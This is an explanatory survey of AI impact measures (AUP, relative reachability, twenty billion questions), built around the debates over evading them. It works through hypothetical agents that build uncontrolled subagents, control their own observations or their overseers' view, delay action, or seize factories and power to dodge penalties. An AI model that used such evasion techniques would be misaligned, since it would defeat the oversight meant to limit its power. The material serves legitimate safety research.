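The setup also makes the agent's task easier by letting it create the subagent in a single action. A real agent would need many steps and would be penalized for using up time and materials needed for other goals, as Turner pointed out about a related device that another commenter had suggested. This is a fair reply, since the penalty for building the subagent might be high enough to deter the agent. But the penalty would then depend on how much effort the construction takes. Once the subagent is running and controls the observations, nothing it does to the rest of the world adds to the agent's penalty.

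### A trivial change with a large penalty

Armstrong also described an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a "scrambler" sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Once the agent switches it on, the scrambler replaces each action with another according to a fixed rule. With *l* possible actions numbered from 0 to *l* − 1, and the null action as number 0, choosing action *i* carries out action *j*, where

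*j* ≡ *i* + *f*(history) mod *l*

and *f* is a function whose values look random but which the agent can calculate. If there are four actions and *f* gives 3, choosing the null action carries out action 3. An agent that really wants to do nothing chooses action 1 instead, because 1 + 3 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4.

The agent can still do everything it could do before, so Armstrong compares the scrambler to translating the agent's actions into another language. AUP nevertheless penalizes the scrambler heavily. With the scrambler on, the idle steps that the agent simulates to calculate the penalty become effectively random actions, and their outcome differs widely from that of real idleness.

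Turner replied that the penalty is right, because switching on the scrambler does change the agent's ability to follow its programmed plan of doing nothing. If the scrambler permuted only the other actions, the penalty would be close to zero. Armstrong accepted this, but still thought the example showed that AUP measures something subtly different from impact. He agreed that overestimating the impact of a harmless action would probably not make the agent behave badly. He mentioned blackmail as an exception, where someone who can switch on the scrambler offers not to do so in return for a favour. The scrambler is thus much less dangerous than the subagent, but both cases depend on the difference between what happens in the world and what AUP's formula takes as input.

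### Intent verification

Turner had anticipated observational wireheading and proposed a rule against it, called intent verification. He observed that an impact penalty gives the agent a reason to do things whose only use is to reduce the penalty. Building the device is an example, because an agent that cared only about its main goal would never build it.

The rule therefore tests each action against the main goal alone, ignoring the impact penalty. The agent compares the best main-goal score it could reach after the action with the best it could reach after doing nothing for one step. If the action does not make the score strictly higher, it gets a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to keep it out of any plan. Suppose the best score after doing nothing for one step is 0.600. Bending a wire into a paperclip raises it to 0.601, so that action avoids the 1.01 penalty, but soldering a circuit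 for the device leaves it at 0.600 and is penalized.

This version works only if actions are small. A single action that built the whole device and also made some paperclips might pass. For large actions, Turner suggested allowing only the null action and the action that is best for the main goal. Seizing control directly would serve the main goal better than first spending resources on a device, so the rule forbids building the device. The agent might then seize control directly, but it would get the ordinary AUP penalty for that.

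Armstrong objected that the rule does not separate honest restraint from evasion. He compared three ways to act:

- maximise the main goal without limits;
- pursue it while really keeping the impact low;
- pursue it without limits while a subagent keeps the penalty low.

The designer wants the agent to pursue its main goal while really keeping its impact low, which requires giving up some of that goal. If the agent's behavior is divided into small enough steps, at least one step must give up some of the goal. In Armstrong's example, a machine asks the agent how many paperclips to make. The agent answers "one", and the machine asks whether it is sure that it does not want more. Until the agent confirms, it could still ask for more. Confirming gives up that possibility, so the rule forbids it, even though a low-impact agent should confirm.

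Turner answered that the rule compares actions with doing nothing, not with the best action. Making one paperclip is better than making none, so a modest plan can pass even though a more ambitious one would score higher. This is true of the plan as a whole, but Armstrong replied that any plan that stops short of the maximum can be broken into steps, some of which look bad even compared with waiting. The two agreed to continue in private, so their public exchange ended without a resolution.

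A commenter called ofer found a more specific fault, which arises because the test ignores the penalty. Suppose the best plan for an agent with no penalty is to seize control of more factories, and making a paperclip the ordinary way takes five steps. To judge the first step, the rule assumes that the agent will ignore the penalty from then on. Such an agent would abandon the half-bent wire and start seizing control, so bending the wire gains it nothing and the step fails. Only the last step of making a paperclip might pass, along with steps towards seizing control. On this account, the rule blocks most legitimate work and leaves the most dangerous steps to be stopped by AUP's ordinary penalty, which the device was meant to defeat.

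Turner granted that the rule has false positives, but he thought that stopping bad behaviour was the harder part and that designers could loosen the rule afterwards. Ofer compared this with a filter that blocks actions at random. Such a filter stops every bad plan at its strictest setting, but loosening it never makes it useful. The comparison is unfair to intent verification, which at least tests something related to evasion, but it shows why blocking bad plans is not enough. The rule also needs a setting that blocks them and still lets the agent work.

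Another commenter pointed out that an action may help the main goal slightly in a way that no other action can. If the agent can make one extra paperclip only by building a machine that also controls its display, then building the machine strictly improves the main goal. The action therefore passes the test, no matter how much the display helps the agent evade the penalty.

Intent verification can also make an agent wait until the last moment. AUP divides time into epochs, long fixed periods such as 100 years, and the agent plans up to the end of the current one. Suppose an epoch has 100 steps and a plan needs 5 of them to earn a score of 1. The agent knows exactly how its world works, so it can be sure that the plan will still succeed later. At step 1, idling leaves the attainable score at 1 and acting cannot raise it, so the rule forbids acting. The same is true at every step up to the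 95th. At step 96, idling would leave too little time and the attainable score would drop to 0, so the agent starts.

Turner agreed that this would happen in such a world, but he did not expect it to be common. Most real agents are unsure that an opportunity will last, and some goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, are better served by starting early. However, Turner also listed as a flaw that the penalty captures less and less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, so an agent that waits would act when the penalty captures the least long-term impact.

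### Measuring the world instead of the observations

Armstrong's remedy was to replace AUP's utility functions with ones that measure real changes in the world. This leads back to twenty billion questions, the penalty on changes in a long list of chosen variables. Suppose the list includes the factory's daily steel use, which would rise from 100 tonnes to 160. A device may keep the agent's display at 100, but the agent knows about the device, so its model still predicts 160 tonnes. With a weight of 0.01 per tonne, the penalty is 0.6. The swap in Armstrong's argument no longer helps the agent either, because the list contains actual steel use, not steel use with two action labels reversed.

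The protection depends on how the designer defines the variables. If "steel use" means only the reading on a meter, just as Armstrong and Levinstein would define share prices by a signal on a wire, the agent can hold the variable steady by controlling the meter. If the list of variables is long and varied, the agent would have to control many instruments, which is much harder than controlling its own display. The penalty would rise if the agent affected any variable it had overlooked.

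The agent also has to estimate these variables, since it can't observe the world directly. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures*, a post that compares several penalties, pointed out that in the real world, a penalty on reachable states measures changes in the agent's beliefs about which states it can reach. This does little harm if the agent judges the plan beforehand with an accurate model, because that model includes the device. It matters more if the agent recalculates the penalty later, after altering its memory or its model. Penalties on world variables therefore remove the incentive to control observations but may leave an incentive to control beliefs.

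Measuring impact through a list of variables also sacrifices two properties that Turner wanted. He hoped for an impact measure that was "value-agnostic", meaning that it needed no information about human values, and that did not depend on how the agent represents the world. AUP seemed to offer both because it considered every computable utility function and used only actions and observations. With a list of variables, someone has to choose what to include, and the definitions must correctly identify steel or air pressure in the agent's model, whatever form that model takes. Armstrong noted that this approach was different in spirit from AUP.

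### Can an impact measure do without human values?

Some researchers doubt that Turner's aim was attainable. If they are right, choosing variables gives up less than it seems to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this doubt in a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which Turner proposed AUP. Shah thought it hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the AI do something useful. He gave the example of a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action except the null action. An agent with that penalty is perfectly safe but never does anything, yet Shah pointed out that the penalty would meet all of Turner's stated criteria except that of being a natural concept.

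Shah suspected that AUP might be nearly as restrictive. People may be a little more likely to switch off the agent after almost anything it does, apart from the familiar reference action that sets the unit of impact. AUP penalises changes in the chance of shutdown, so the agent might have to avoid all those actions. He suggested testing AUP on the task of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He expected AUP either to prevent this or to allow some other plan that causes a catastrophe, partly because people might learn from the design how to build a dangerous AI.

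Turner saw the sensitivity to shutdown as an advantage. If people will switch off an agent that does things they dislike, the agent has a reason to avoid those things, even though nobody has told it what people value. Shah replied that a measure that relied heavily on this effect would be a way of learning human values, and so would no longer be independent of them. Turner disagreed, because the designer would not have to supply any information about values.

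Turner acknowledged in his original proposal that an agent that avoids disapproval may still do small harmful things if it is practically sure that nobody will find out. This matters for observational wireheading because an agent that can control what it sees may also be able to control what its overseers see. If it can, their disapproval cannot compensate for a penalty that the agent has already evaded.

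Turner's more general reply was to warn against mistaking "I don't see how to do this" for "it can't be done", as researchers had done before with impact measures. He asked critics for an example of a catastrophe with a low objective impact, and said he had not seen one. He also suggested testing their reasoning on the "easy problem of wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its reward. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function doesn't need a list of all the bad ways of getting reward, though someone using the critics' reasoning might conclude that the designer has to write one, and so has to specify human values. A change in the design of an impact measure may likewise achieve what at first seemed to need a list of values.

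This is a good reason not to treat Shah's claim as proved, and Shah said that he had not proved it. But the easy problem differs importantly from observational wireheading, because its remedy only has to protect the present reward function, which already contains whatever the designer has specified. In AUP, the auxiliary utility functions contain no such information, and Armstrong showed that treating similar-length programs alike leaves no way to prefer a sensible measure of paperclips to a silly one.

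Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that an impact measure might have any two of three properties: allowing large effects, working without a fixed description of the world, and making few assumptions about human values. He thought AUP could allow small good effects with few such assumptions and no fixed description. He also thought an agent capable of large good effects might avoid catastrophes with few assumptions about values if the designer supplied a description of the world. This is a narrower hope than a measure that works for every agent and task, and it allows the designer to use a list of world variables.

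Victoria Krakovna, who proposed relative reachability, agrees with Shah. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she said that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and value-agnostic. The host, Daniel Filan, compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the world's weather a year later with an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. Both change a great deal, but people seem to care much more about one than the other. Krakovna added an example from Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill may matter a lot if the water is special in some way, so the robot needs to know something about people's preferences to tell the cases apart. She was not sure how much she liked that example, but she accepted the general point.

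Krakovna also thought it was not very important for a measure to be value-agnostic. Designers could include human preferences by choosing which features of the world the measure covers, or how much weight it gives to different reachable options. One objection is that designers who have to learn human preferences anyway might as well teach the agent human values in full and drop the impact measure. Krakovna was unsure about that, but suggested that a separate penalty might make the agent's reward easier to interpret, because one identifiable part would specify low impact.

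## Can an agent escape the penalty by building another agent?

The subagent in Armstrong's 2018 argument defeated the penalty by controlling what the agent observed. In 2020 he described subagents that do not control the agent's observations. They exploit the fact that attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability are indexical, meaning that both measure what the agent itself could do. These measures can therefore miss what a machine built by the agent could do. Armstrong worked through several cases and collected them in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which uses a small grid world.

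### A blue button and a red button

The agent is a robot that moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three parts lie within its reach, and it can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. A door just west of the button lets robots through only from west to east.

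A red button defines the penalty. The only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. As long as the agent works alone, its attainable utility for that reward is

V(*s*) = γᵈ

where *d* is the number of turns it needs to get there. It starts eight turns away, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the starting value is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The penalty measures how far V moves from its value in the baseline.

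Being close to the red button represents power that the designer does not want the agent to have, though nothing bad happens at the button itself. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that lingers there has a small chance of escaping into the real world.

### Why building is free under stepwise inaction

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is zero whenever the agent's latest action was the null action ∅, because the baseline state and the current state are identical. An agent that has built a subagent can therefore do nothing forever without penalty, whatever the subagent does. For example, if the subagent manipulates the Shanghai stock exchange while the agent does nothing, the manipulation appears in both states and adds no penalty. This holds for every deviation measure, including twenty billion questions.

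Only the construction could raise the penalty, and the agent can avoid that too. It builds the second robot without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then whatever the agent wants, and then attaches the legs. Throughout, the agent's fastest way to the red button is to walk there itself, and the subagent stays still long enough not to help or get in the way. So the attainable utility after each building step is the same as it would have been after ∅.

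Armstrong also gives a more general construction for AUP with any list of auxiliary rewards. He assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action and gives the subagent this program:

- if the agent starts to pursue one of the auxiliary rewards as well as it can on the next turn, dismantle yourself;
- otherwise, pursue the agent's main task.

The Q-value of an auxiliary reward is calculated on the assumption that the agent will pursue that reward from the next turn on. In that calculation the subagent always dismantles itself, which leaves the agent where it would have been without it:

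Qᵢ(*s*, *build*) = Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) for every auxiliary reward *i*

The penalty for building is therefore zero. In reality the agent never pursues an auxiliary reward, so the subagent never dismantles itself.

This construction works only if the subagent can tell what the agent is doing and can undo its own existence. The subagent's work on the main task also must not serve any auxiliary reward better than the agent could alone. Otherwise, the agent's best plan for that reward would be to let the subagent keep working, and its Q-value for that reward would rise.

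An earlier example, in a post titled *Appendix*, shows the danger more clearly. An agent is in a long corridor with alcoves along one side. Once it steps onto an alcove's glowing square, it can teleport anywhere from then on. It can reach the red button only by teleporting. The agent starts two moves from the nearest glowing square, so it needs three turns to reach the red button, and its attainable utility is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Moving one step closer would raise that to 0.81. If the penalty is heavy, the agent zigzags down the corridor towards its blue button, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square.

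If the agent builds a subagent instead, the subagent walks into the nearest alcove and teleports to the blue button in three turns. The agent benefits whenever walking to the button would take over three turns longer than building the subagent. The penalty keeps the agent from gaining the ability to teleport, as intended, but the subagent now has that ability and works for the agent.

Flo, who summarised this example for an AI alignment newsletter, doubted that the subagent would be so free. In the example, the subagent may have to weaken the agent to keep the agent's attainable utility constant, and Flo expected a large penalty for building a subagent that would do this. Armstrong replied that in the general construction, the subagent has an obligation only on its first turn.

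### What inaction rollouts change

Krakovna objected that a stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts to catch any delayed effect, whether or not there is a subagent. Armstrong therefore had to show that a subagent could avoid the penalty even with rollouts.

In Armstrong's first attempt, the subagent stayed restrained until the agent released it by spinning on the spot. The commenter Gurkenglas noticed that the spin would raise the penalty, because the subagent moves freely in the simulation that starts with a spin but not in the one that starts with waiting. Armstrong accepted this and corrected the post.

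The corrected version works only if the simulation uses some policy other than doing nothing. The subagent preserves the agent's attainable utility as long as the agent follows the simulated policy, and acts freely once the agent departs from it. The agent then departs from it by standing still, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers simulate a policy better than doing nothing, but if that policy is fixed, the subagent can use the agent's departure from it as the signal to act freely.

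If the simulation has the agent do nothing, the subagent cannot distinguish the simulation from reality, because the real agent is also doing nothing, so the subagent has to keep respecting the penalty. The same applies if the simulation uses the agent's actual policy. Armstrong concludes that in both cases, the penalty behaves from the subagent's creation onwards as if it used the ordinary inaction baseline. How well rollouts work against subagents therefore depends on how well that baseline works.

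### The inaction baseline: 28 turns or 9

Nothing in the grid moves by itself, so the world in which the agent never acted is simply the starting state, with an attainable utility of 0.43. Armstrong begins with a penalty that counts only increases:

D = max(0, V(*s*) − 0.9⁸)

The agent gets a penalty on every square from which it could reach the red button in fewer than eight turns. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. On the closest square, one move from the red button, V would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47. If the penalty has a large weight, the agent takes a winding corridor that stays away from the red button. That route takes 28 turns, so the blue button's reward of 1 is worth only 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 at the start.

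A subagent can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns, when the reward is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387. If building the subagent takes *b* turns, the plan is worth 0.9⁹⁺ᵇ, which is more than the 0.052 for walking as long as *b* is below 19. With ten turns of building, for example, the plan is worth about 0.135, over twice as much.

The subagent passes the red button without adding to the penalty because V depends on how many turns the agent itself would need to reach the button. When the subagent is one turn from the button, the agent is still at its starting point, eight turns away, so V stays at 0.43.

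Building a subagent lets the agent escape the penalty only if the agent can't give the subagent orders. Suppose the subagent is standing just north of the red button and would obey a shout of "go south". The agent's best plan for the auxiliary reward would then be to shout, so V would jump to 0.9 and the penalty would be as high as if the agent stood there itself. The agent should also fix the subagent's program early and make it hard to change, since an almost finished robot that it could still reprogram might raise V. A penalty intended to limit the agent's power thus gives it a reason to release a machine that nobody controls, which seems worse than a machine the agent controls.

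In the grid described so far, the subagent is just faster. It can also make possible a task that the agent would otherwise have to give up. Suppose the designer removes the one-way door. Near the end of the winding corridor, the agent could now turn back through the doorway to the red button, so its last four squares are seven, six, five and four turns away from it. The penalties on those squares add up to

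(0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷) − 4 · 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.53

With a weight of 2, this penalty is already larger than the one point the agent would get from the blue button by walking there itself. If the agent stays at home and sends a subagent, the walk adds no penalty.

### Why the formula cannot just include the subagent

An obvious fix is to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, which would then measure how soon either robot could reach the red button. Armstrong argues that this requires a definition of a subagent, which nobody has, and a way to specify what the subagent could have done.

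Armstrong replaces the second robot with a boulder, which the agent sets rolling down the short corridor, past the red button and onto the blue one. To include the boulder in the penalty, the formula would have to cover the case where the boulder decides to turn south, which makes no sense because its momentum fixes its path. But a robot with a fixed program can't turn south either, since physics determines its path too. Armstrong asks how the formula could distinguish the two.

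An agent could get around a rough definition of a subagent, even one that distinguishes robots from boulders and catches most other cases, because the agent chooses what to build. It would have a reason to look for machines that do the work of a subagent but fall just outside the definition.

Giving the subagent the same penalty does not help either. Armstrong notes that the subagent can have exactly the same goal as the agent, the main reward minus the penalty, because the penalty still refers to the original agent. In the toy simulations of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent avoided creating successors with materially different reward functions. But an agent with an impact penalty can copy its reward function exactly and still produce a successor that the penalty barely restrains.

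Two later proposals for safe agents assume a definition of agent creation without supplying one. Both concern corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, wants corrigible agents to create only corrigible agents, and so penalizes each action that would create an incorrigible one by more than the whole range of the acting agent's action values. The proof assumes that the set of such actions is known. Hudson leaves a full definition of agent-creating actions to other work and suggests that, for now, the set could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That might cover much of what a software agent could do today, but it would not cover Armstrong's grid example, where the agent builds a robot from three parts by moving objects.

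*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of AUP as one of five goals in strict order of priority, with the task last. An explicit "spawn" command creates new agents, and every agent created this way inherits all five goals. This is reasonable for software whose operators control how new processes start. The guarantee does not cover an agent that builds another through ordinary actions, and checking the new agent afterwards has limits too. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. A check over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a subagent could be programmed to wait until the check ends.

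Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of building a helper. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* likewise said that the penalty does not distinguish between subagents and humans. The commenter argued that if the designer deleted the comparison with inaction and penalised all attainable utility, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. Turner partly disagreed, saying that if the state of the world is fully visible, that change would stop people from actually achieving those goals.

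### From "do not be able to" to "do not do"

The one remaining restriction on the subagent is that it has to take the long way round if the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, where anyone passing through must step on it. If the agent sent the subagent through the short corridor, the agent's own best plan for the auxiliary reward would be to wait for the subagent to reach the button. V would then rise step by step from 0.9⁷ to 1, and the penalties would add up to about 2.25.

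So the agent must avoid gaining the ability to press the red button quickly, while the subagent only has to avoid pressing it. Armstrong sharpens this difference with an auxiliary reward given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can walk onto the button, wait one extra turn and leave, without earning the reward or raising V. The agent would get a penalty for following the same path, because V is calculated as if the agent would pursue the auxiliary reward as well as it could, which would mean not waiting the extra turn.

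Armstrong describes this as a change from AUP to something like twenty billion questions. The penalty now restricts only what happens to the auxiliary rewards, not what could happen to them. This is a weaker safeguard than the original twenty billion questions, for which Armstrong and Levinstein chose variables so that almost any attempt to gain power would disturb some of them. Randomly drawn auxiliary rewards are not chosen this way. Armstrong expects that a subagent could often become very powerful without changing them much, and could then control them directly.

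Turner did not accept that AUP always turns into twenty billion questions. If the auxiliary rewards were every weighted sum of the pixels in a camera image, he said, the resulting restriction would not look like a list of world variables. He also pointed out that the teleporter example expands what the agent can do, since the agent can program a robot to react to the whole history of events and can make requests of that robot. He considered this legitimate but wanted it stated.

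### Lost power and gained power

Penalties on lost abilities hold up better. Suppose the penalty counts only decreases in V, the red button is 15 turns away, and the second robot has no legs of its own. To make it mobile, the agent has to give up its own legs. Its attainable utility before this is 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.206. Without legs, and without control over the subagent, there are two possibilities:

- The subagent does not step on the red button within 15 turns. The agent can't get there either, so V falls and the agent gets a penalty.
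- The subagent does step on it in time. V does not fall while the subagent approaches, but the red button pays only once. Afterwards V is 0, and the agent gets a penalty of 0.206 on every later turn.

An obedient subagent avoids both outcomes. If the agent can order the subagent to the red button in time, V stays high enough, and the subagent can walk past the red button to the blue one. But then the agent has kept the ability the penalty was meant to preserve.

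Armstrong's general argument compares the agent with the pair of robots. Let P be the best value that the agent could reach for some auxiliary reward, given how the subagent will respond, minus the baseline value. Let P₂ be the same quantity if both robots pursued that reward together. Anything the agent can bring about, the pair can bring about too, so

P₂ ≥ P

A penalty on losses shrinks as the value that could be reached grows. An agent and the agent it builds could together reach at least as much value as the first agent alone, so the pair's loss is never larger than the first agent's, and limiting the first agent's loss also limits the pair's. For example, if the baseline is 0.43 and the first agent alone could reach 0.40, the pair could reach at least 0.40, so its loss is at most 0.03.

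The inequality does not protect against gains. The agent alone may be able to reach only 0.43, a measured gain of zero, while the pair could reach 0.9. The penalty does limit the value that the two robots actually produce, because the agent's best plan for an auxiliary reward does at least as well as its actual behaviour. If the best plan yields no more than 0.43, the actual behaviour can't yield more either.

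AUP penalises gains and losses alike, so the subagent has to avoid both. Armstrong compares this to a penalty on the cash in his pocket, which he could keep low by spending the cash and carrying a bank card to get more whenever he wanted. In the grid, the agent might give the subagent the only pair of legs. The subagent then stays within eight squares of the red button, ready to go there on request. The agent never makes the request, but V remains at 0.43 because the subagent would take exactly eight turns to arrive.

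A realistic penalty would have many auxiliary rewards, and the subagent would have to satisfy such a condition for each of them. Armstrong thinks a powerful subagent could do this by keeping the actual value of each reward at or below the baseline and promising to raise it if the agent asked. His extreme case is an agent sealed inside its own subagent, which has promised to obey orders that the agent will never give. The subagent is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions. An agent can also achieve a similar effect on the penalty without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions.

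### Results by measure and baseline

Armstrong summarised his conclusions in two tables, which combine as follows. A penalty is "neutralised" if building a subagent lets the agent escape it.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent? | Neutralised under stepwise inaction? | Neutralised under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability (counts losses) | Yes | Yes | No |
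| AUP (counts gains and losses) | Probably | Yes | Mostly: gains yes, losses no |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent cannot avoid the twenty billion questions penalty by delegating to a subagent, because the penalty is not indexical, meaning it is not defined in terms of the agent itself. Building the subagent may not raise the penalty, since the subagent can sit in its box without changing any listed variable, but using it to change the world will.

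The results for the two indexical measures differ because of the direction of the penalty, not because one uses states and the other uses rewards. A commenter had suggested protecting AUP by giving it one auxiliary reward for each state, as relative reachability does. Armstrong replied that the two measures have formally the same problem, because under either one a subagent gives the agent more power than the formula shows. Relative reachability is meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, so this hidden power does not defeat its purpose, but it does defeat AUP's, because AUP is also meant to prevent gains in power.

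Naiff and Goel agree that subagents do not directly break relative reachability, but they point out that the measure does not stop the agent from gaining power. A sufficiently powerful agent has so many available actions that it can change the world drastically and still be able to reach the states the measure tracks. They argue that extra power weakens the "twenty billion questions" measure less, because it counts the changes themselves.

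### The exchange between Krakovna and Armstrong

Armstrong's early comparison of the three measures treated the problem mainly as a fault of AUP. Krakovna replied that he should separate the effects of the baseline and the deviation measure. She expected that the twenty billion questions measure would also fail under stepwise inaction, and that AUP would avoid the problem under the inaction baseline. Armstrong confirmed her first prediction. His analysis of the inaction baseline contradicts her second, except for losses of power.

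Krakovna also argued that the penalty would apply to building a subagent if the auxiliary rewards were well chosen. In her view, the rollouts missed the subagent in Armstrong's original example because the auxiliary reward counted only the agent's own presses of the red button, and because the subagent never went to the button. In the later grid world, any robot's press counts, so only the second reason applies. She concluded that the agent can avoid the penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, and that the designer can choose rewards so that any subagent will achieve at least one.

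Her example was a reward for reaching any state other than the one the environment was in before the subagent existed. Without a subagent, the environment stays in that original state throughout the simulated idle time. With one, the simulation includes a different state at least once, so the two simulations differ and the penalty is positive.

Armstrong first objected that this requires identifying subagents in general, which he suspected was impossible. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state. She is right about this example, since the reward does not distinguish between a robot, a boulder and a moved chair.

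But the example is weak because a harmless action, such as walking one square and stopping, also leaves the starting state and so triggers this reward just as building a subagent does. Once the state has changed, the reward does not depend on how much more the subagent changes. Krakovna's example therefore shows that building a subagent can carry a penalty, but not that this penalty is larger than the one for ordinary work.

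Armstrong's second objection was about that comparison. The designer wants the agent to act, so they set the penalty weight low enough that some useful plan is worth its penalty. Building a subagent that can finely adjust the auxiliary values might then incur a smaller penalty than any safe plan. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters. She said she had only wanted to show that building a subagent does not avoid penalties, and that the penalty would reflect whatever the subagent does to the environment during the rollouts.

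Krakovna also identified a reason an agent might want a subagent even with rollouts in place. On the winding road where an idle driver soon crashes, a stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise the agent repeatedly for turning the wheel, whereas the inaction baseline does not. By building a subagent to drive, the agent effectively switches to the inaction baseline for the rest of the journey and avoids these penalties. She saw this as a general fault of inaction rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

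Armstrong last replied that rollouts lead back to his results for the inaction baseline. In the teleporter example, neither the agent nor the subagent can press the red button, but the subagent can still become able to teleport, while the agent can't. Krakovna's remedy would need an auxiliary reward that depends on the teleporting or on something the subagent does with it, so the designer would have to foresee which effects matter.

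Armstrong proved that a suitable program exists under his assumptions, but not that a real agent could build the subagent with little penalty. He called the construction process the part of his argument most open to criticism. Building takes many steps and uses resources, and the subagent would have to compensate for both in every auxiliary value. His argument that a superintelligent agent could do this relies on examples in small grids and on the lack of a proof that it is impossible.

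One commenter also suspected that the subagent's program was circular, because the subagent's actions depend on whether the agent is pursuing the auxiliary reward, and the best way to pursue that reward depends on the subagent's actions. Armstrong first suggested that the subagent could read the agent's mind, but the commenter said this breaks the assumption that an agent's inner workings lie outside its environment. Armstrong then gave a simpler answer for the grid. If the subagent gets out of the way whenever the agent starts to move towards the red button, moving there is the agent's best plan for the auxiliary reward, and the subagent only has to watch where the agent goes.

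## Can the penalty be redesigned so that evading it does not pay?

An agent can evade the attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty by using subagents or devices that control observations. Both methods work because the agent optimizes its task reward R, while AUP measures its ability to get a different, auxiliary reward. In 2020 Turner tried to remove this mismatch by changing what the penalty measures.

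By then he saw AUP mainly as a penalty on gaining power. His "catastrophic convergence conjecture" is that goals that don't match human values tend to make catastrophic plans optimal, because such plans involve seizing power. If that is right, an agent that does not gain power will not cause a catastrophe, and the penalty needs no information about human values.

Survival, the auxiliary reward from the off-switch example, seems a good choice for this purpose, because an agent that gathers resources or avoids shutdown raises the survival score it could attain. Turner thought the penalty would catch all the classic catastrophe scenarios if the comparison covered enough time, such as acting and then waiting a week versus just waiting a week. But a capable agent would look for plans that make it much better at its own goal without making it measurably better at surviving. For example, it could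 build a machine that keeps its chance of survival at the original level whenever it tries to survive.

### The agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward

Turner's repair was to use R itself as the auxiliary reward:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = λ · | Q_R(*s*, *a*) − Q_R(*s*, ∅) | / Q_R(*s*, ∅)

An agent that maximises R would seek power in order to get more R. If becoming better able to get R always incurs a penalty, the agent no longer has that reason to seek power. The machine no longer helps it evade the penalty either, because the penalty and the goal both use R, which can't stay fixed for one while rising for the other.

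One might object that the agent does not maximise R but the penalised reward, R_AUP, and could become much better at getting that while holding its measured ability at R constant. Turner answered with an inequality. For every state *s*,

V\*_R(*s*) ≥ V\*_AUP(*s*)

where V\* is the most that the agent can expect from *s* onwards if it pursues the reward in question optimally. The proof is short. The penalty is never negative, so any course of action earns at most as much R_AUP as R, and the same must hold for the best course of action.

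Turner concluded that the agent would have little reason to build a subagent. To cancel the penalty, the subagent would have to keep Q_R(*s*, *a*) close to Q_R(*s*, ∅) from then on, which would stop the agent from getting better at earning its reward, R. He granted that a weaker incentive remains, because small fluctuations in attainable reward also incur penalties, and an agent might build a subagent, or commit itself to permanent inaction, to smooth them out.

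But the inequality sets only an upper limit on V\*_AUP, which can be far lower. Suppose the agent could get 100 if it ignored the penalty (V\*_R) but expects only 5 with the penalty included (V\*_AUP). If it finds a way to avoid the penalty, V\*_AUP can rise from 5 to nearly 100 while V\*_R stays at 100. Turner mentioned this possibility in a footnote and did not think it was a big problem, but the evasions that still work after his repair depend on it.

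### The final formula

Q_R includes the reward an action earns immediately, so the repaired penalty penalises all the task reward the agent collects. Turner therefore compared only the agent's prospects from the next state onwards. The agent can then earn any amount of reward in a single step without penalty, provided the step does not improve its later prospects. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if maximising immediate reward is safe.

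Turner also changed the denominator. Dividing by Q_R(*s*, ∅) shrinks the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful, and he thought late gains in power were the worrying ones. An agent might raise its attainable reward from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. He instead divided by V\*_R(*s*) − Q_R(*s*, ∅), which is what the agent loses by idling for one step, and the agent idles if that loss is zero.

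Last, he dropped the penalty on losses. A cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to get R than the best plan would, and so does collecting a reward that is available only once. Neither should count against it. The result is

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ · max( E[V\*_R(*s′*)] − E[V\*_R(*s″*)], 0 ) / ( V\*_R(*s*) − Q_R(*s*, ∅) )

where *s′* is the state after the action and *s″* the state after idling. In words, the agent gets its task reward minus a penalty for any improvement in its future prospects compared with idling, and the unit for that improvement is the cost of one idle step. Turner thought that even a randomly chosen action could serve as ∅, as long as it did not systematically help the agent. Apart from λ, the designer needs only a prediction of how well the agent could do at its own task.

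Suppose an agent's best plan for making paperclips is to seize control of a factory, and the plan is worth 100 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Idling for one step delays the plan and lowers its value by 1, to 99, so the penalty's denominator is 1. After the first step of the takeover, the agent can expect 100/0.99 ≈ 101.01, compared with 100 after idling, so the penalty is 1.01λ. Bending a wire into a paperclip by hand earns 0.1 immediately and leaves the takeover exactly as available as idling does, so it incurs no penalty. A takeover that needs ten such steps incurs a total penalty of nearly 10λ, so with a large enough λ, the agent keeps bending wire.

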